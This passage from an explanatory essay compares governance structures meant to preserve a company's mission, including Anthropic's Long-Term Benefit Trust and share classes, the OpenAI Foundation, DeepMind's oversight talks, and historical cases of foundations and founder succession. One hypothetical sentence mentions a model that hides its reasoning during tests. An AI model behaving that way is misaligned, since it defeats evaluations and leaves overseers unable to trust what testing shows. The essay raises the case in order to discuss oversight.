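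Outsiders kept the company where it was mainly for the town's sake. But the deed's purpose was to support the school, and the trustees could plausibly say that selling would serve the school better. The school did well anyway, and its endowment had reached $12.1 billion when The Chronicle of Philanthropy described it. By then, though, the state had investigated the trust several times over its spending and its board members' pay.

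### Ben & Jerry's and the limits of a contract

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield opened an ice-cream shop in Vermont in 1978 and built a company known for its politics. When they sold it to the consumer-goods group Unilever in 2000, they kept no controlling shares. Their protection was the merger agreement, which required Ben & Jerry's to remain a separate subsidiary with an independent board whose members chose their own successors. The board had primary responsibility for the social mission and the integrity of the brand, and Unilever for finance, operations and everything else.

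The agreement seems to have worked tolerably well for two decades. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in the Israeli-occupied West Bank. Unilever responded in 2022 by selling the Israeli business to Avi Zinger, the local manufacturer, who would keep selling in the West Bank. The independent board sued, arguing that the sale contradicted the company's values and that the founders had insisted on explicit wording to protect the brand (Fortune, 2022). Unilever replied that this was an operational and financial decision, and therefore its own to make.

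Both readings are reasonable, because choosing where to sell ice cream is a business decision and can also be a political one. A judge refused to block the deal while the case continued, and Zinger already had the business when the two sides settled in December 2022.

In November 2024 the board sued again, accusing Unilever of suppressing the board's statements about the war in Gaza. It later alleged that Unilever had forced out the chief executive. Greenfield resigned in September 2025 after 47 years, saying the independence on which the founders had based the sale was gone. According to BakeryandSnacks' *Ben & Jerry’s and Unilever’s court battle enters a decisive phase* (2026), the board's May 2026 complaint alleged a coordinated effort to strip it of its powers, while Unilever maintained that it had acted within its contractual rights.

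In December 2025 Unilever spun off its ice-cream division as the Magnum Ice Cream Company, which became the owner of Ben & Jerry's. Unilever kept 19.9% of Magnum. Within days, Magnum limited Ben & Jerry's directors to nine years, including years already served. The limit removed the chair, Anuradha Mittal, who had joined in 2008, and two others. Insurance Journal's *Ben & Jerry's Board Says More Directors Face Removal* (2025) reported that three more would lose their seats unless they completed training, accepted new eligibility rules and signed what the board called an "allegiance pledge".

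Magnum says that the rules bring Ben & Jerry's into line with its other businesses, that the directors had become ineligible and that the contract allows all this. The directors say that Magnum dismantled the board in breach of the 2000 agreement and overrode its bylaws. ConfectioneryNews' *Inside Magnum and Ben & Jerry's legal battle* (2026) sets out both positions. Look's *Ben & Jerry's Board Members Say Magnum Blocked Appointment of New Director* reports that the directors also accused Magnum of blocking their attempt to appoint a former employee.

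By late January 2026, six of the eight directors had gone, and the other two had links to Magnum or Unilever (Bloomberg Law, *Ben & Jerry’s Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud*, 2026). In March the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, the charity that the brand funds, joined the lawsuit. On 21 August a federal judge dismissed seven of the ten claims and part of an eighth (Stempel, *Judge narrows Ben & Jerry's lawsuit accusing Unilever of silencing social activism*) and made Magnum the main defendant in place of Unilever (Mishra, *Magnum welcomes pruning of Ben & Jerry’s lawsuit*, 2026).

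Those claims may still succeed. Even if they all do, the directors will already have lost their seats, and Magnum will still own the company and control its budget. Cohen now campaigns to free Ben & Jerry's from Magnum, as Fortune's *They ain't got no soul* (2026) describes. He is in effect seeking an ownership solution 26 years after the sale.

### Which arrangement withstood which pressure

Foundation ownership has held up best against founders' departures and unwanted buyers. Hershey's trust rejected a possible merger with Cadbury in 2007, according to Fortune (2016), and no bidder can take over Zeiss or Novo Nordisk without the foundation's consent. The contract at Ben & Jerry's also outlasted the founders' control, but it failed once the parent company disagreed strongly enough with the board. The parent could act before the dispute was resolved, and the board had to persuade a judge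 to change anything.

Neither method protects a purpose from everyone. A state can change or ignore the law on which a foundation rests. The Nazi government changed Zeiss's statute, and the authorities in Soviet-occupied Germany took its factories. At Hershey the threat came from the trustees, and the charter mattered only because an attorney general had the right to go to court. Zeiss's current statute gives a similar right to every employee. Employees are less likely than an official to be seeking election, and more likely to notice a change.

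Money is a harder problem for AI companies. Thomsen and colleagues warn that foundation ownership suits businesses that can pay for most of their own growth, and that American law heavily penalises foundations that control 20% or more of a company. A ban on outside shareholders like Zeiss's would have prevented Anthropic from selling shares to the public in November 2026. Novo Nordisk's two classes of share suit AI companies better, and OpenAI and Anthropic have built their own arrangements around the OpenAI Foundation and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

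Copying the share structure would not be enough for a safety lab. Zeiss's foundation must keep its companies running, and Novo Nordisk's must give its companies a stable basis, so neither has often had to choose between the business and its purpose. A safety lab may have to delay its best product or let a competitor overtake it. If its controlling body had a charter like Novo Nordisk's, the members could refuse to do either and still be fulfilling their duty.

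## Who controls Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Anthropic and OpenAI have each placed a body with a public purpose above the business. Neither body exists mainly to keep a company stable, as Novo Nordisk's foundation does. Anthropic's trustees share power with the founders. The OpenAI Foundation has more formal power, but when OpenAI reorganised in 2025, most of the Foundation's directors also sat on the board it supervises. Google DeepMind has no comparable body. Its founders negotiated for one for years but failed to get it.

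### Who elects Anthropic's board

Anthropic's certificate of incorporation, which sets the company's basic legal rules, includes its public purpose, according to its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the version of its prospectus dated 17 November. The balancing duty of a public benefit corporation allows but does not require a director to vote to delay a profitable product for humanity's sake. At most companies, only shareholders can elect, remove or sue directors.

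Anthropic gave this as its reason for setting up the Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. The Trust has seats for five trustees, who have no financial interest in the company. It holds a special Class T share that lets it elect and remove most of the directors. Anthropic described the Trust as a different kind of shareholder and expected it to leave ordinary commercial decisions alone and concentrate on extreme risks. For example, the trustees would ensure that managers had good reason to test models for catastrophic dangers and did not simply race to be first to market.

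The Trust fills four of the board's seven seats, according to *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article in the Swiss magazine Bilanz. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous forum post from early October, lists who held the seats. Ordinary shareholders had elected Dario and Daniela Amodei, and investors with preferred shares had elected Yasmin Razavi. The Trust had chosen Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The Trust's fourth seat had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May.

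That vacancy ended the Trust's majority, leaving its appointees with three of the six occupied seats. If those three had disagreed with the other three directors, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, would normally have broken the tie under the rules then in force. The trustees could have restored their majority at any time by filling the seat.

KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters article from late October, reports that Narasimhan and Liddell, who both owed their seats to the Trust, made up the board's safety and risk committee. It also describes a weaker safeguard for nominations and governance. Because the Trust controls most board seats, Anthropic counts as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules and does not need an independent committee for these matters. Anthropic has used this exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on that committee.

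### One share with 50.1% of the vote

Anthropic completed its public offering on 20 November, selling 1.127 billion Class A shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026). Under the prospectus, it was to issue the founders' Class F share immediately before completion. That share carries a majority of the general vote, so it also decides the election of the directors whom the Trust does not choose.

The company now has five classes of shares, as Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains.

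| Class | Who holds it | Part of the general vote | Other rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, co-founders and others | 49.9%, shared among all holders | A financial stake |
| F | The Founder LLC (one share) | 50.1% | No financial stake |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | None | Elects and removes a majority of directors; no financial stake |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | None | Votes on a few specified matters; no financial stake |
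| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | A financial stake; usually becomes Class A if sold to an unaffiliated buyer |

An investment fund that bought 20% of all Class A shares would have 9.98% of the general vote (20% of 49.9%) and no vote on the Trust's four seats. Even if it bought every Class A share, the Founder LLC would outvote it by 50.1% to 49.9%. Anthropic cannot dilute the founders' majority by issuing more shares, and it warned investors in the prospectus that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a shareholder vote.

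Each co-founder also owns about 240 million Class A shares, worth almost $20 billion at the offer price. Lichtenberg reports that a co-founder could give away 98% of them, leaving about 4.8 million, and keep a say over the Class F vote. The founders can therefore honour their giving pledge without losing control. Dario Amodei has additional votes because, according to Rijo, two charities have irrevocably given him the right to vote their shares.

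No single founder controls the Founder LLC. While all seven remain members, four of them must agree on how to vote the Class F share. If they cannot, the LLC divides its votes in the same proportions as the Class A holders, which leaves the decision to the other shareholders. For example, if the Class A holders split 60–40 in favour of a proposal, the LLC would split its 50.1 points the same way, and the final result would be 60–40. The Class F share also lapses if too many founders leave.

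Employees' Class E shares let them vote on what *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) calls specified protections, but not in ordinary elections. Employees lose the shares if they join a competitor, but not if they leave for other work. This rule keeps competitors' staff from voting on Anthropic's affairs, but it also removes the votes of anyone who leaves for a rival because they think Anthropic has abandoned its mission.

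Anthropic has put a further 846.8 million Class N shares, about 5% of the company, into a Public Benefit Fund. The shares were worth about $70 billion at the offer price. They carry no general vote, so the fund can spend heavily on good causes but has no shareholder influence over the company.

### The trustees

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. Trustees were originally meant to serve one-year terms and elect their successors. Anthropic has since said that they choose successors in consultation with the company. Letting trustees choose their successors, as many Danish foundations do, protects the trust from outside takeover but can leave no one to correct it if it drifts. The short terms also mean that trustees who fall out with their colleagues may lose their seats within a year.

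By October 2026 only one of the original five, Neil "Buddy" Shah, remained. Shah, who chairs the Trust, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, a global health charity. Lichtenberg lists three others:

- Richard Fontaine, who runs the Center for a New American Security, a national security think tank
- Ben Bernanke, the economist who led the US Federal Reserve during the 2008 financial crisis
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who also advises the government on national security

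The fifth seat was vacant. Days before Anthropic published its prospectus, Kahn (2026) reported Stubbs's appointment in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*. Kahn expected the share sale to put more pressure on the company's unusual governance.

These trustees are eminent, and their careers do not depend on Anthropic. Anthropic (2026) said in its July announcement of Bernanke's appointment that trustees hold no equity in the company. But none of the four became known for AI safety research. The original group included Paul Christiano, who had founded the Alignment Research Center to work on that subject. Mowshowitz concludes that the Trust looks like a good governance body but not like an AI safety body.

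His criticism matters most when the evidence is technical. If Anthropic's researchers say a model sometimes hides its reasoning during tests, and the head of product says the tests were badly designed, an economist and a health executive will need help deciding who is right. They could hire advisers or appoint a safety researcher to the empty seat. However, a trustee with a background in finance or diplomacy may be better at saying no to a powerful chief executive.

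### What the trustees can stop

According to Bilanz, the Trust can block important company decisions. Popular AI cites a passage in the prospectus that seems to contradict this, where Anthropic says the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. Both accounts can be true if the trustees act through the directors they appoint.

If Anthropic's managers wanted to release a model on Monday and the trustees considered it dangerous, the trustees could not forbid the release. They could ask the four Trust directors to vote against it and, if those four refused, replace them with four others, who could then outvote the remaining three directors. The founders could not use their 50.1% to keep the old directors, because the Class F share carries no vote on those seats. But the trustees would have to know about the danger, agree among themselves and find four willing people, probably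 within a few days.

The trustees have a stronger position if someone tries to buy Anthropic. Under Delaware law, a merger normally needs the approval of both the board and a majority of shareholders' votes. Either the Trust's directors, voting on the board, or the founders, voting as shareholders, could block a sale. Changing the public purpose in the certificate would normally require the same two votes. Anthropic is therefore well protected against an outside buyer and a sudden change of purpose, but less so against a bad product decision, which neither the shareholders nor the trustees vote on.

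Anthropic must also give the Trust advance notice of certain actions. loops gives as examples the transfer of a sufficiently capable model and the transfer of a majority of the company's shares. Such transfers could give someone else control of the technology or the company, and early notice gives the trustees time to instruct or replace directors.

The Trust also has a small public role. In its first annual report on its mission, Anthropic (2026) assessed its own progress under five headings, from solving the technical problems of AI safety to sharing AI's benefits, and ended with commentary from the trustees. Publishing the trustees' view each year could help outsiders notice a dispute, but so far Anthropic has both written the assessment they comment on and published the report.

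### What could dismantle the Trust

For three years, outsiders could not read the agreement that governs the Trust. On 22 October 2026, Bilanz still described the Trust's rules as undisclosed. Four days later, Anthropic filed the trust agreement and the founders' agreement as exhibits to its prospectus, so the common complaint that the trust agreement is secret is out of date.

Anthropic never intended the Trust's first form to be permanent. In 2023 it called the Trust an experiment and said that most changes would need the agreement of the trustees and either the board or the other shareholders. It also included "failsafe" provisions that let a large enough majority of shareholders change the Trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The required majority would rise as the Trust gained power over the board. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Morley, Berger and Simmerman, 2023),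 written by outside lawyers who advised Anthropic on the design, also describes a way to bypass the trustees.

There is a reasonable case for letting shareholders override the trustees. A self-appointing body of five people could become incompetent or pursue its own cause, and without an override nobody could correct it. Ernst Abbe tried to bind the Zeiss foundation permanently, which led to a court case about how much of his statute anyone could change. But an override is also the obvious tool for shareholders who think the trustees are costing them too much money.

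The certificate of incorporation that loops examined in October contains no shareholder override. Converting the Class T share into an ordinary one requires consent from the Trust and from large majorities of several share classes. From this, loops inferred that any means of dissolving the Trust must be in the trust agreement.

Press accounts from before the public offering put the required shareholder majority at 85%. If that threshold still applied and counted general votes, the Class F share would have changed its effect. Class A holders together have only 49.9% of the votes, so they could not reach 85% without the founders. The founders would need another 34.9 points, or about 70% of the Class A votes. Mowshowitz, however, reads the October filing as letting the founders overrule the Trust if the employees join them. Employees' votes on specified protections may make this possible.

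Under either version, the founders would be central to any attempt to overrule the trustees. As long as they support the Trust, outside investors will find it very hard to remove. The Trust is a weaker check on the founders themselves, who could try to persuade their employees, many of whom own valuable shares, that the trustees had gone too far. That attempt could well fail, because a public fight would be embarrassing and the employees might well side with the trustees.

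If the Class T share passed to someone with no commitment to Anthropic's mission, the directors would still have to follow the public benefit provisions in the company's certificate, according to KSL. Those provisions would require them to balance several interests, but they would no longer have the trustees Anthropic added because it thought that duty was not enough.

### The OpenAI Foundation and the terms of October 2025

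OpenAI's current structure dates from 28 October 2025, when it turned its capped-profit company into OpenAI Group PBC. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and received about 26% of the new company, then worth roughly $130 billion. Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest. The Foundation also received a right to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Its percentage falls whenever OpenAI issues new shares to other investors, but its power over the board does not depend on the size of its stake.

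The OpenAI Foundation appoints every director of OpenAI and can remove them, whereas Anthropic's trustees choose only a majority of its board. The attorneys general of Delaware and California made the Foundation's control a condition of accepting OpenAI's reorganisation, and their terms cover safety in some detail.

The most important term concerns the Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the Foundation's board, not the company's. The committee oversees the company's safety and security work. It can require additional safeguards and halt the release of a model, even one that OpenAI would otherwise be free to release. Anthropic's trustees would have to work through the board to stop a release.

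The directors' duty to consider only the mission is stricter than a public benefit corporation's usual duty to balance interests, but it applies only to questions that count as safety or security. A decision to give an AI agent access to customers' bank accounts could be a safety question or an ordinary product decision, depending on who describes it.

Under the Delaware terms, the committee's chair can also attend meetings of the company's board and its committees, and receive the same safety and security information as the company's directors. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, was the chair when OpenAI reorganised. OpenAI must give the attorneys general advance notice of significant changes to its governance.

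Fortune (2026) reported in June on a paper that rates Anthropic's structure above OpenAI's but concludes that neither company has resolved the tension between mission and money. The article notes that a supermajority of Anthropic's investors can terminate its Trust. OpenAI's investors have no similar right over the Foundation, a charity supervised by state officials. But those officials can consent to changes in their agreement with OpenAI. One critic told Fortune he would not be surprised if OpenAI went back to the attorneys general to modify it, should the company's structure make it hard to sell shares to the public at a good price.

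### Two boards with mostly the same members

The Foundation's power to dismiss the company's directors is a weak check if those directors also sit on the Foundation's board. When OpenAI reorganised, seven of the Foundation's eight directors, including Altman, also sat on the company's board, and only Kolter did not.

Critics of the restructuring see the two boards as one group of people with two sets of duties. If the company's board approved a release that the Foundation ought to oppose, the seven directors who sit on both boards would have to reverse their own decision as representatives of the charity. They could do so if new evidence had appeared, but otherwise they are unlikely to, and they would be even less likely to remove themselves from the company's board.

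As a partial remedy, OpenAI agreed with Delaware that, within a year of the reorganisation, at least two of the Foundation's directors, including the committee's chair, would not serve on the company's board. These directors would not have taken part in the company's decisions. That makes dissent within the Foundation more likely, but two directors cannot outvote seven.

There is also a practical argument for having some directors sit on both boards, because they know what the company is doing and can act without waiting for a briefing. A fully separate charity board might meet four times a year and depend on what managers chose to show it. Independence alone did not make an earlier version of the nonprofit's board effective. Several of its members came from outside the company, and it dismissed Altman in November 2023, but he was back within days.

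A better arrangement would give a majority of the Foundation's directors access to the company's meetings but no seat on its board. The committee's chair already attends on those terms. These directors could know as much as the present ones and still judge decisions they had not made.

The Foundation's wealth creates a second conflict. If delaying a model lowered the company's value by 10%, the Foundation would lose $13 billion at the October 2025 valuation, which it could otherwise spend on medical research or other charitable work. Its directors might sincerely believe that a quick release would do more good than a delay. Anthropic's trustees have no such endowment to protect, but also none to pay for independent research or a long legal dispute.

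### DeepMind's ethics board and the failed talks

DeepMind's founders tried to secure independent oversight before either OpenAI or Anthropic existed. When Google bought the company in January 2014, the founders asked for an ethics board as part of the deal, and press reports at the time said Google had agreed. In 2019, The Economist's sister magazine 1843 described an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement under which the ethics board would control any artificial general intelligence that DeepMind created.

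The board's power over AGI would have put the most valuable thing DeepMind could produce outside Google's control. But Google never published the board's membership or any of its decisions, so outsiders could not tell whether the board was meeting or whether Google would obey it. The trigger was also distant and vague. Until somebody decided that DeepMind had created AGI, the agreement did not obviously restrain Google's use of DeepMind's technology.

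DeepMind's founders also sought a separate legal structure. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that they had negotiated with Google for years, and that one of their proposals was a legal structure used by nonprofit groups. They reasoned that a single company should not control such powerful technology. Google ended the talks that spring. According to the newspaper, a review council made up mostly of senior Google executives would oversee DeepMind's work.

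DeepMind could offer Google little in return for independence because it had already sold its shares and become dependent on Google. Its founders could have threatened to resign, but Google would have kept the company, its research and much of its staff. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, designed their oversight while they still controlled their own shares and could require investors to accept it. Ben & Jerry's directors could take their contract to court, but DeepMind's agreement, whatever its exact terms, never had a public test of that kind.

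In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research group. The combined lab is a division of Google, and Hassabis reports to Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and its parent company, Alphabet. In April 2025 Google DeepMind described two internal safety bodies, the Responsibility and Safety Council and the AGI Safety Council, which Shane Legg led. The councils may strongly influence research and releases, but their leaders are employees, and Google could reorganise or close the councils without outside approval.

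Alphabet's shareholders elect its board. Larry Page and Sergey Brin have shares with ten votes each, and together they held slightly more than half of all votes, according to Alphabet's 2025 proxy statement. They could protect Google DeepMind's mission, much as Anthropic's founders can protect theirs. But Alphabet is an ordinary company, so its directors have no legal duty to balance profit against a public benefit, and no trustee or charity chooses any of them.

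### Overseers, powers and information

The table compares the people who could overrule each lab's managers. For OpenAI, it shows the terms of October 2025.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main overseer | Long-Term Benefit Trust | OpenAI Foundation | Alphabet's board |
| Who appoints the overseers | Existing trustees, in consultation with Anthropic | The Foundation's existing directors | Alphabet's shareholders, with Page and Brin holding most votes |
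| Power over the lab's leadership | Elects and removes four of seven directors | Appoints and removes every director | Chooses Alphabet's chief executive |
| Power over a model release | None directly | Safety and Security Committee can halt it | Can stop it, but has no special duty to do so |
| Right to information | Advance notice of certain major actions | Committee chair attends company board meetings and receives safety information | Whatever Alphabet's managers report to the board |
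| Overseers' financial interest | None in Anthropic | The Foundation owns a large stake | Directors represent shareholders |

OpenAI's overseers have the strongest formal powers, and Anthropic's are the most financially independent of the company they oversee. Google DeepMind's have full authority but no particular reason to use it for safety. OpenAI's design would be the best of the three if the Foundation's directors were as separate from OpenAI's business as Anthropic's trustees are from Anthropic's. But the same people sit on the boards of both the Foundation and the business, so it is hard to prefer OpenAI's design to Anthropic's.

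Anthropic's weakest point is the information its trustees receive. They get notice when the company plans to transfer a model or sell a majority of its shares, but that would not alert them to a worrying test result on a model that Anthropic intends to release itself. They would probably have to hear about that from managers or the directors they appointed. Anthropic could fix this by giving the Trust every safety evaluation when the chief executive receives it, along with the right to question the researchers who carried it out.

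## Rules for replacing a founder

Founders still run the companies that Anthropic's trustees and the OpenAI Foundation oversee. Someone will eventually have to replace those founders, and how their successors are chosen affects how much of the original purpose they keep.

### Weber's six methods

The table lists Weber's six ways of finding a successor. The last column is an inference from how each method works, not part of his account.

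| Method | How it works | Example | Likely effect on the founder's purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search by signs | Followers look for someone with certain marks or qualities | The search for a child to be the next Dalai Lama | Whoever interprets the signs, or governs until the child grows up, can change the purpose |
| Revelation | An oracle, a vision or the drawing of lots picks the person | The choice of Saul as king of Israel | Followers can hardly dispute the choice, but the new leader may not understand the purpose |
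| Designation by the leader | The leader names a successor | Roman magistrates | A founder can pick someone who shares the purpose, but only for one generation |
| Designation by qualified staff | The leader's closest followers choose, and the community accepts their choice | Bishops and popes | The purpose is safe while the choosers believe in it, but they may prefer someone who protects their own positions |
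| Heredity | The leader's gift is thought to run in the family | Hereditary kings | The heir may not care about the purpose |
| Office | A ritual gives authority to whoever holds the post | Ordination of Catholic priests | The purpose can survive weak leaders, but may shrink to the duties of the post |

Movements often combine these methods. A founder may name the first successor, and a committee may choose the second. Companies also combine methods when a departing chief executive recommends a successor and the board appoints one.

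### How the Shakers replaced Ann Lee

Ann Lee, whose followers believed that Christ's spirit had returned in her, led a few Shakers from England to New York in 1774. She died in 1784. James Whittaker, one of her closest English followers, succeeded her but died in 1787. Joseph Meacham, an American preacher Lee had converted, then became leader.

Meacham had support from both designation and revelation. Shaker testimonies printed in 1816 quote Lee as prophesying that Meacham would gather the church into order. He had been dead for 20 years by then, so believers may have embellished the prophecy in retelling it.

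Meacham made Lucy Wright his co-leader and gathered the scattered Shakers into villages where they held property in common. The two built a central ministry that appointed the elders and eldresses of each village. Members signed a covenant in 1795. Wright led the Shakers for 25 years after Meacham died in 1796. When she died in 1821, the ministry compiled the rules of daily life into what became known as the Millennial Laws. From then on, the ministry filled its own vacancies.

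Meacham made even worship orderly. Lee's followers had shaken, whirled and shouted as the spirit moved them, and he taught them a dance with set steps instead.

The Shakers kept Lee's central demands, celibacy and the confession of sins, long after everyone who had known her was dead. But her successors were mostly responsible for common property and the ministry. They preserved her purpose through rules that added a great deal to it, and a small community in Maine was still following that way of life in the 2020s.

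### Oneida and the founder's son

John Humphrey Noyes, who founded the Oneida commune in 1848, taught that people could live free of sin and claimed a special commission from God. In 1877 he made his son Theodore the commune's leader. Theodore was an able doctor who had come to doubt his father's religion. Many members objected, and within a year Noyes took back the leadership.

By then a faction of members was openly challenging Noyes's authority, and clergymen outside the commune were campaigning against its sexual practices. In June 1879 he fled to Canada, fearing prosecution for sex with underage girls. That August, at his suggestion, the members gave up complex marriage. In January 1881 they turned the commune into a joint-stock company and divided its shares among themselves.

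Oneida failed partly because many younger members wanted ordinary marriages, and a better successor might not have changed their minds. But Noyes had also never built an office that members would respect whoever held it. Theodore's authority therefore depended on whether members believed in him, while the Shaker ministry could appoint a new leader when it lost one.

Another son, Pierrepont, later made Oneida a leading silverware manufacturer. Succession by a son therefore worked for the business after it had failed for the commune, probably because running a factory did not require believing in his father's theology.

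Businesses have also done worse, on average, under hereditary succession. *Inside the Family Firm* (2007), by Morten Bennedsen and colleagues, studied more than 5,000 changes of chief executive at Danish companies. Families may keep control when a company is already in trouble, so the study needed to separate the successor's effect from the company's earlier condition. It used the sex of the departing chief executive's first child, which is a matter of chance, because those whose first child was a boy were more likely to hand over to a relative. Choosing a relative lowered annual operating profit, measured as a share of the company's assets, by at least four percentage points. The study measured only profit, so it does not settle whether relatives are better at protecting a company's purpose.

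### Alcoholics Anonymous and the National Council on Alcoholism

In *Charisma and Its Routinization in Two Social Movement Organizations* (1986), Harrison Trice and Janice Beyer compared two organisations with closely related origins. Bill Wilson and Robert Smith, both heavy drinkers who had stopped, started Alcoholics Anonymous (AA) in 1935. In 1944, Marty Mann, one of the first women to recover through AA, founded what became the National Council on Alcoholism to persuade the public that alcoholism was an illness.

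Trice and Beyer identified five conditions for turning a founder's personal authority into something lasting:

1. An administration separate from the founder puts the programme into practice.
2. Rites and ceremonies transfer the founder's authority to other people.
3. Written and spoken traditions carry the founder's message.
4. The successor resembles the founder enough to represent that message.
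5. The organisation stays committed to the original mission.

They concluded that AA had made this change and the council largely had not. AA's members adopted its Twelve Traditions in 1950, a few months before Smith died. The Traditions describe leaders as "trusted servants" who do not govern, and require groups to refuse outside money. Members take turns in most posts, and delegates from across the United States and Canada meet at a yearly conference. Wilson handed final responsibility to this conference in 1955.

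AA handled the fourth condition unusually, by having no single successor. At meetings, members tell their stories of drinking and recovery, and experienced members guide newcomers, so thousands of people do a small part of what Wilson and Smith did. Mann, by contrast, ran the council until 1968 and was its best-known speaker. A group that depends on one person's speeches and donor contacts has more difficulty replacing that person.

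Wilson lived for more than 15 years after the handover, long enough to test the new arrangement. He wanted recovering alcoholics to hold a majority of seats on AA's board of trustees, and the conference put him off for about a decade before agreeing in 1966. When he began promoting a vitamin as a treatment for alcoholism, the trustees had enquiries about it sent to a separate office so that nobody would mistake his campaign for AA's. The conference and trustees could therefore refuse their founder, even though members still revered him.

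Trice and Beyer studied only two organisations, so they could not tell which conditions mattered most. Their fifth condition is also very close to the result it is supposed to explain. AA's local groups need little more than a room and some coffee, an advantage no AI lab has. The council depended on wealthy donors and later on government money, which may explain part of the difference between it and AA.

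### Guessing what Walt Disney would have done

Walt Disney died in December 1966. He left detailed plans, but no one at the company was his equal. His older brother Roy postponed retirement to finish the company's Florida resort, and died in December 1971, less than three months after it opened. Executives who had worked under Walt then ran the company, and for years they asked what Walt would have done.

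Walt Disney's successors could not reliably tell what he would have done, even when he had left instructions. In a film recorded weeks before his death, he described EPCOT as a working city of about 20,000 people where companies would test new technology. In 1982 his successors opened a theme park under that name. They could defend the park as faithful to his interest in technology, or as a sensible retreat from a plan that only he could have carried out.

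The question also made Disney cautious. The company kept making family films while audiences changed, and by 1984 its share of the American box office was about 4%. That year it paid the investor Saul Steinberg about $325 million to drop a takeover attempt. Ron Miller, Walt's son-in-law, had started a separate label for films for adults, but that September the board replaced him as chief executive with an outsider, Michael Eisner.

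Tim Cook, who succeeded Steve Jobs at Apple, has said that Jobs told him never to ask what Jobs would do, and just to do what was right. This advice helps a company that needs good new products, but it is riskier for a safety lab, whose next chief executive may sincerely think that releasing a dangerous model is right. The lab would do better to give future chief executives a question they can answer from evidence, such as whether outside testers found the model safe enough by a published standard.

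### How Anthropic's founder share ends

Anthropic has written much more precise rules than any of these organisations had when their founders left. The rules determine who votes the Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the general vote.

A founder can lose their place in the Founder LLC by quitting, dying, selling too many shares or being removed for "cause", according to *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), Ya Libnan's reprint of a Reuters article about an early copy of the prospectus. Lichtenberg reports from the published filing that the share itself disappears once the number of founders in the LLC, out of the original seven, has been below three for 90 days.

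Power becomes more concentrated as founders leave. Any four of the seven founders can now direct the vote (Wise, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*). If nobody takes the empty places and a simple majority is still enough, the number needed falls to three when five founders remain and to two when three remain.

| Founders left in the LLC | Number who must agree to direct 50.1% of the vote |
|---|---|
| 7 or 6 | 4 |
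| 5 or 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 |
| 2 or fewer, for 90 days | The share ends |

If only Dario and Daniela Amodei and one other founder remained, the siblings could decide the majority vote by themselves. Anthropic's founders therefore check one another most effectively now, and would do so least effectively just before their share expired.

When the founders disagree over the mission, the deadlock rule could also give the decision to the people with the least reason to put the mission first. Suppose six founders remain, and they split three against three over a merger that would bring in money but weaken the company's safety work. The LLC's votes would then follow those of the Class A shareholders, most of whom bought shares to make money. The rule does stop one faction of founders from using the whole 50.1% against the other.

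The founders can also influence who succeeds them. According to Dina, the published filing lets each of the seven name confidential, ranked successors. This is what Weber called designation by the leader, but a prophet's followers usually knew whom he had chosen and could accept or reject that person. Anthropic's staff and shareholders will not know the names in advance.

The founder share could outlast all seven founders if their successors count towards the minimum of three. Ya Libnan describes the share as starting to end when two or fewer "co-founders or their successors" remain, whereas Lichtenberg mentions only founders. If successors do count, people the public had never heard of could hold a majority of the general vote, and "founder control" would be a misleading name.

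### How many seats could outside shareholders change?

According to KSL, Anthropic's board will divide into three groups of similar size once the Class F share is gone. Directors will serve three-year terms, with one group up for election each year. Lawyers call this a staggered board, and companies once used it widely to slow hostile takeovers.

With seven seats, the groups would have three, two and two members. The Trust elects four directors, which leaves three for the general vote. KSL does not specify how those three seats would be spread across the groups, so the table shows the two extremes. The table assumes that all three seats are now up for election every year, as is usual on a board without staggered terms, and that the Trust keeps its four seats.

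| Situation | Seats outside shareholders could change in one year |
|---|---|
| Founder share in force, founders agree | None, if the founders object |
| Founder share in force, founders deadlocked | Up to three |
| Founder share gone, one general seat in each group | One |
| Founder share gone, all three general seats in the same group | Three in one year, none in the next two |

In a deadlock, the founders' own Class A shares would also count. The seven founders hold about 1.7 billion of them, roughly 10% of all the company's shares. If they give away 80%, as they have pledged, they will own about 2%, which would give them little influence over elections after the Class F share expired.

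Outside shareholders could not win a board majority in any of these situations, because they could fill at most three of the seven seats. But while they currently cannot remove any director the founders want to keep, under the later rules they could probably replace one a year, and all three over three annual meetings.

The staggered terms would matter most if the Trust also lost its special share. Ordinary shareholders would then elect all seven directors. A hostile buyer with most of the votes could win a majority of an unstaggered board at one annual meeting, but would need two meetings to win four seats on a staggered board. The remaining directors would have about a year to find another buyer, go to court or appeal to regulators.

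Staggered terms make bad directors as hard to remove as good ones. Under Delaware law, shareholders normally cannot remove a director from a staggered board before the term ends unless they can show misconduct or another serious cause. If the board abandoned Anthropic's mission, shareholders who cared about it would normally have to wait for the directors' terms to end. The Trust could act faster if it kept its present power to remove the directors it elects.

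None of these rules determines who would succeed Dario Amodei as chief executive. The board would choose, and the Trust's four directors could outvote the other three. Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left. The trustees' choices of their own successors would then matter a great deal.

### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind have published

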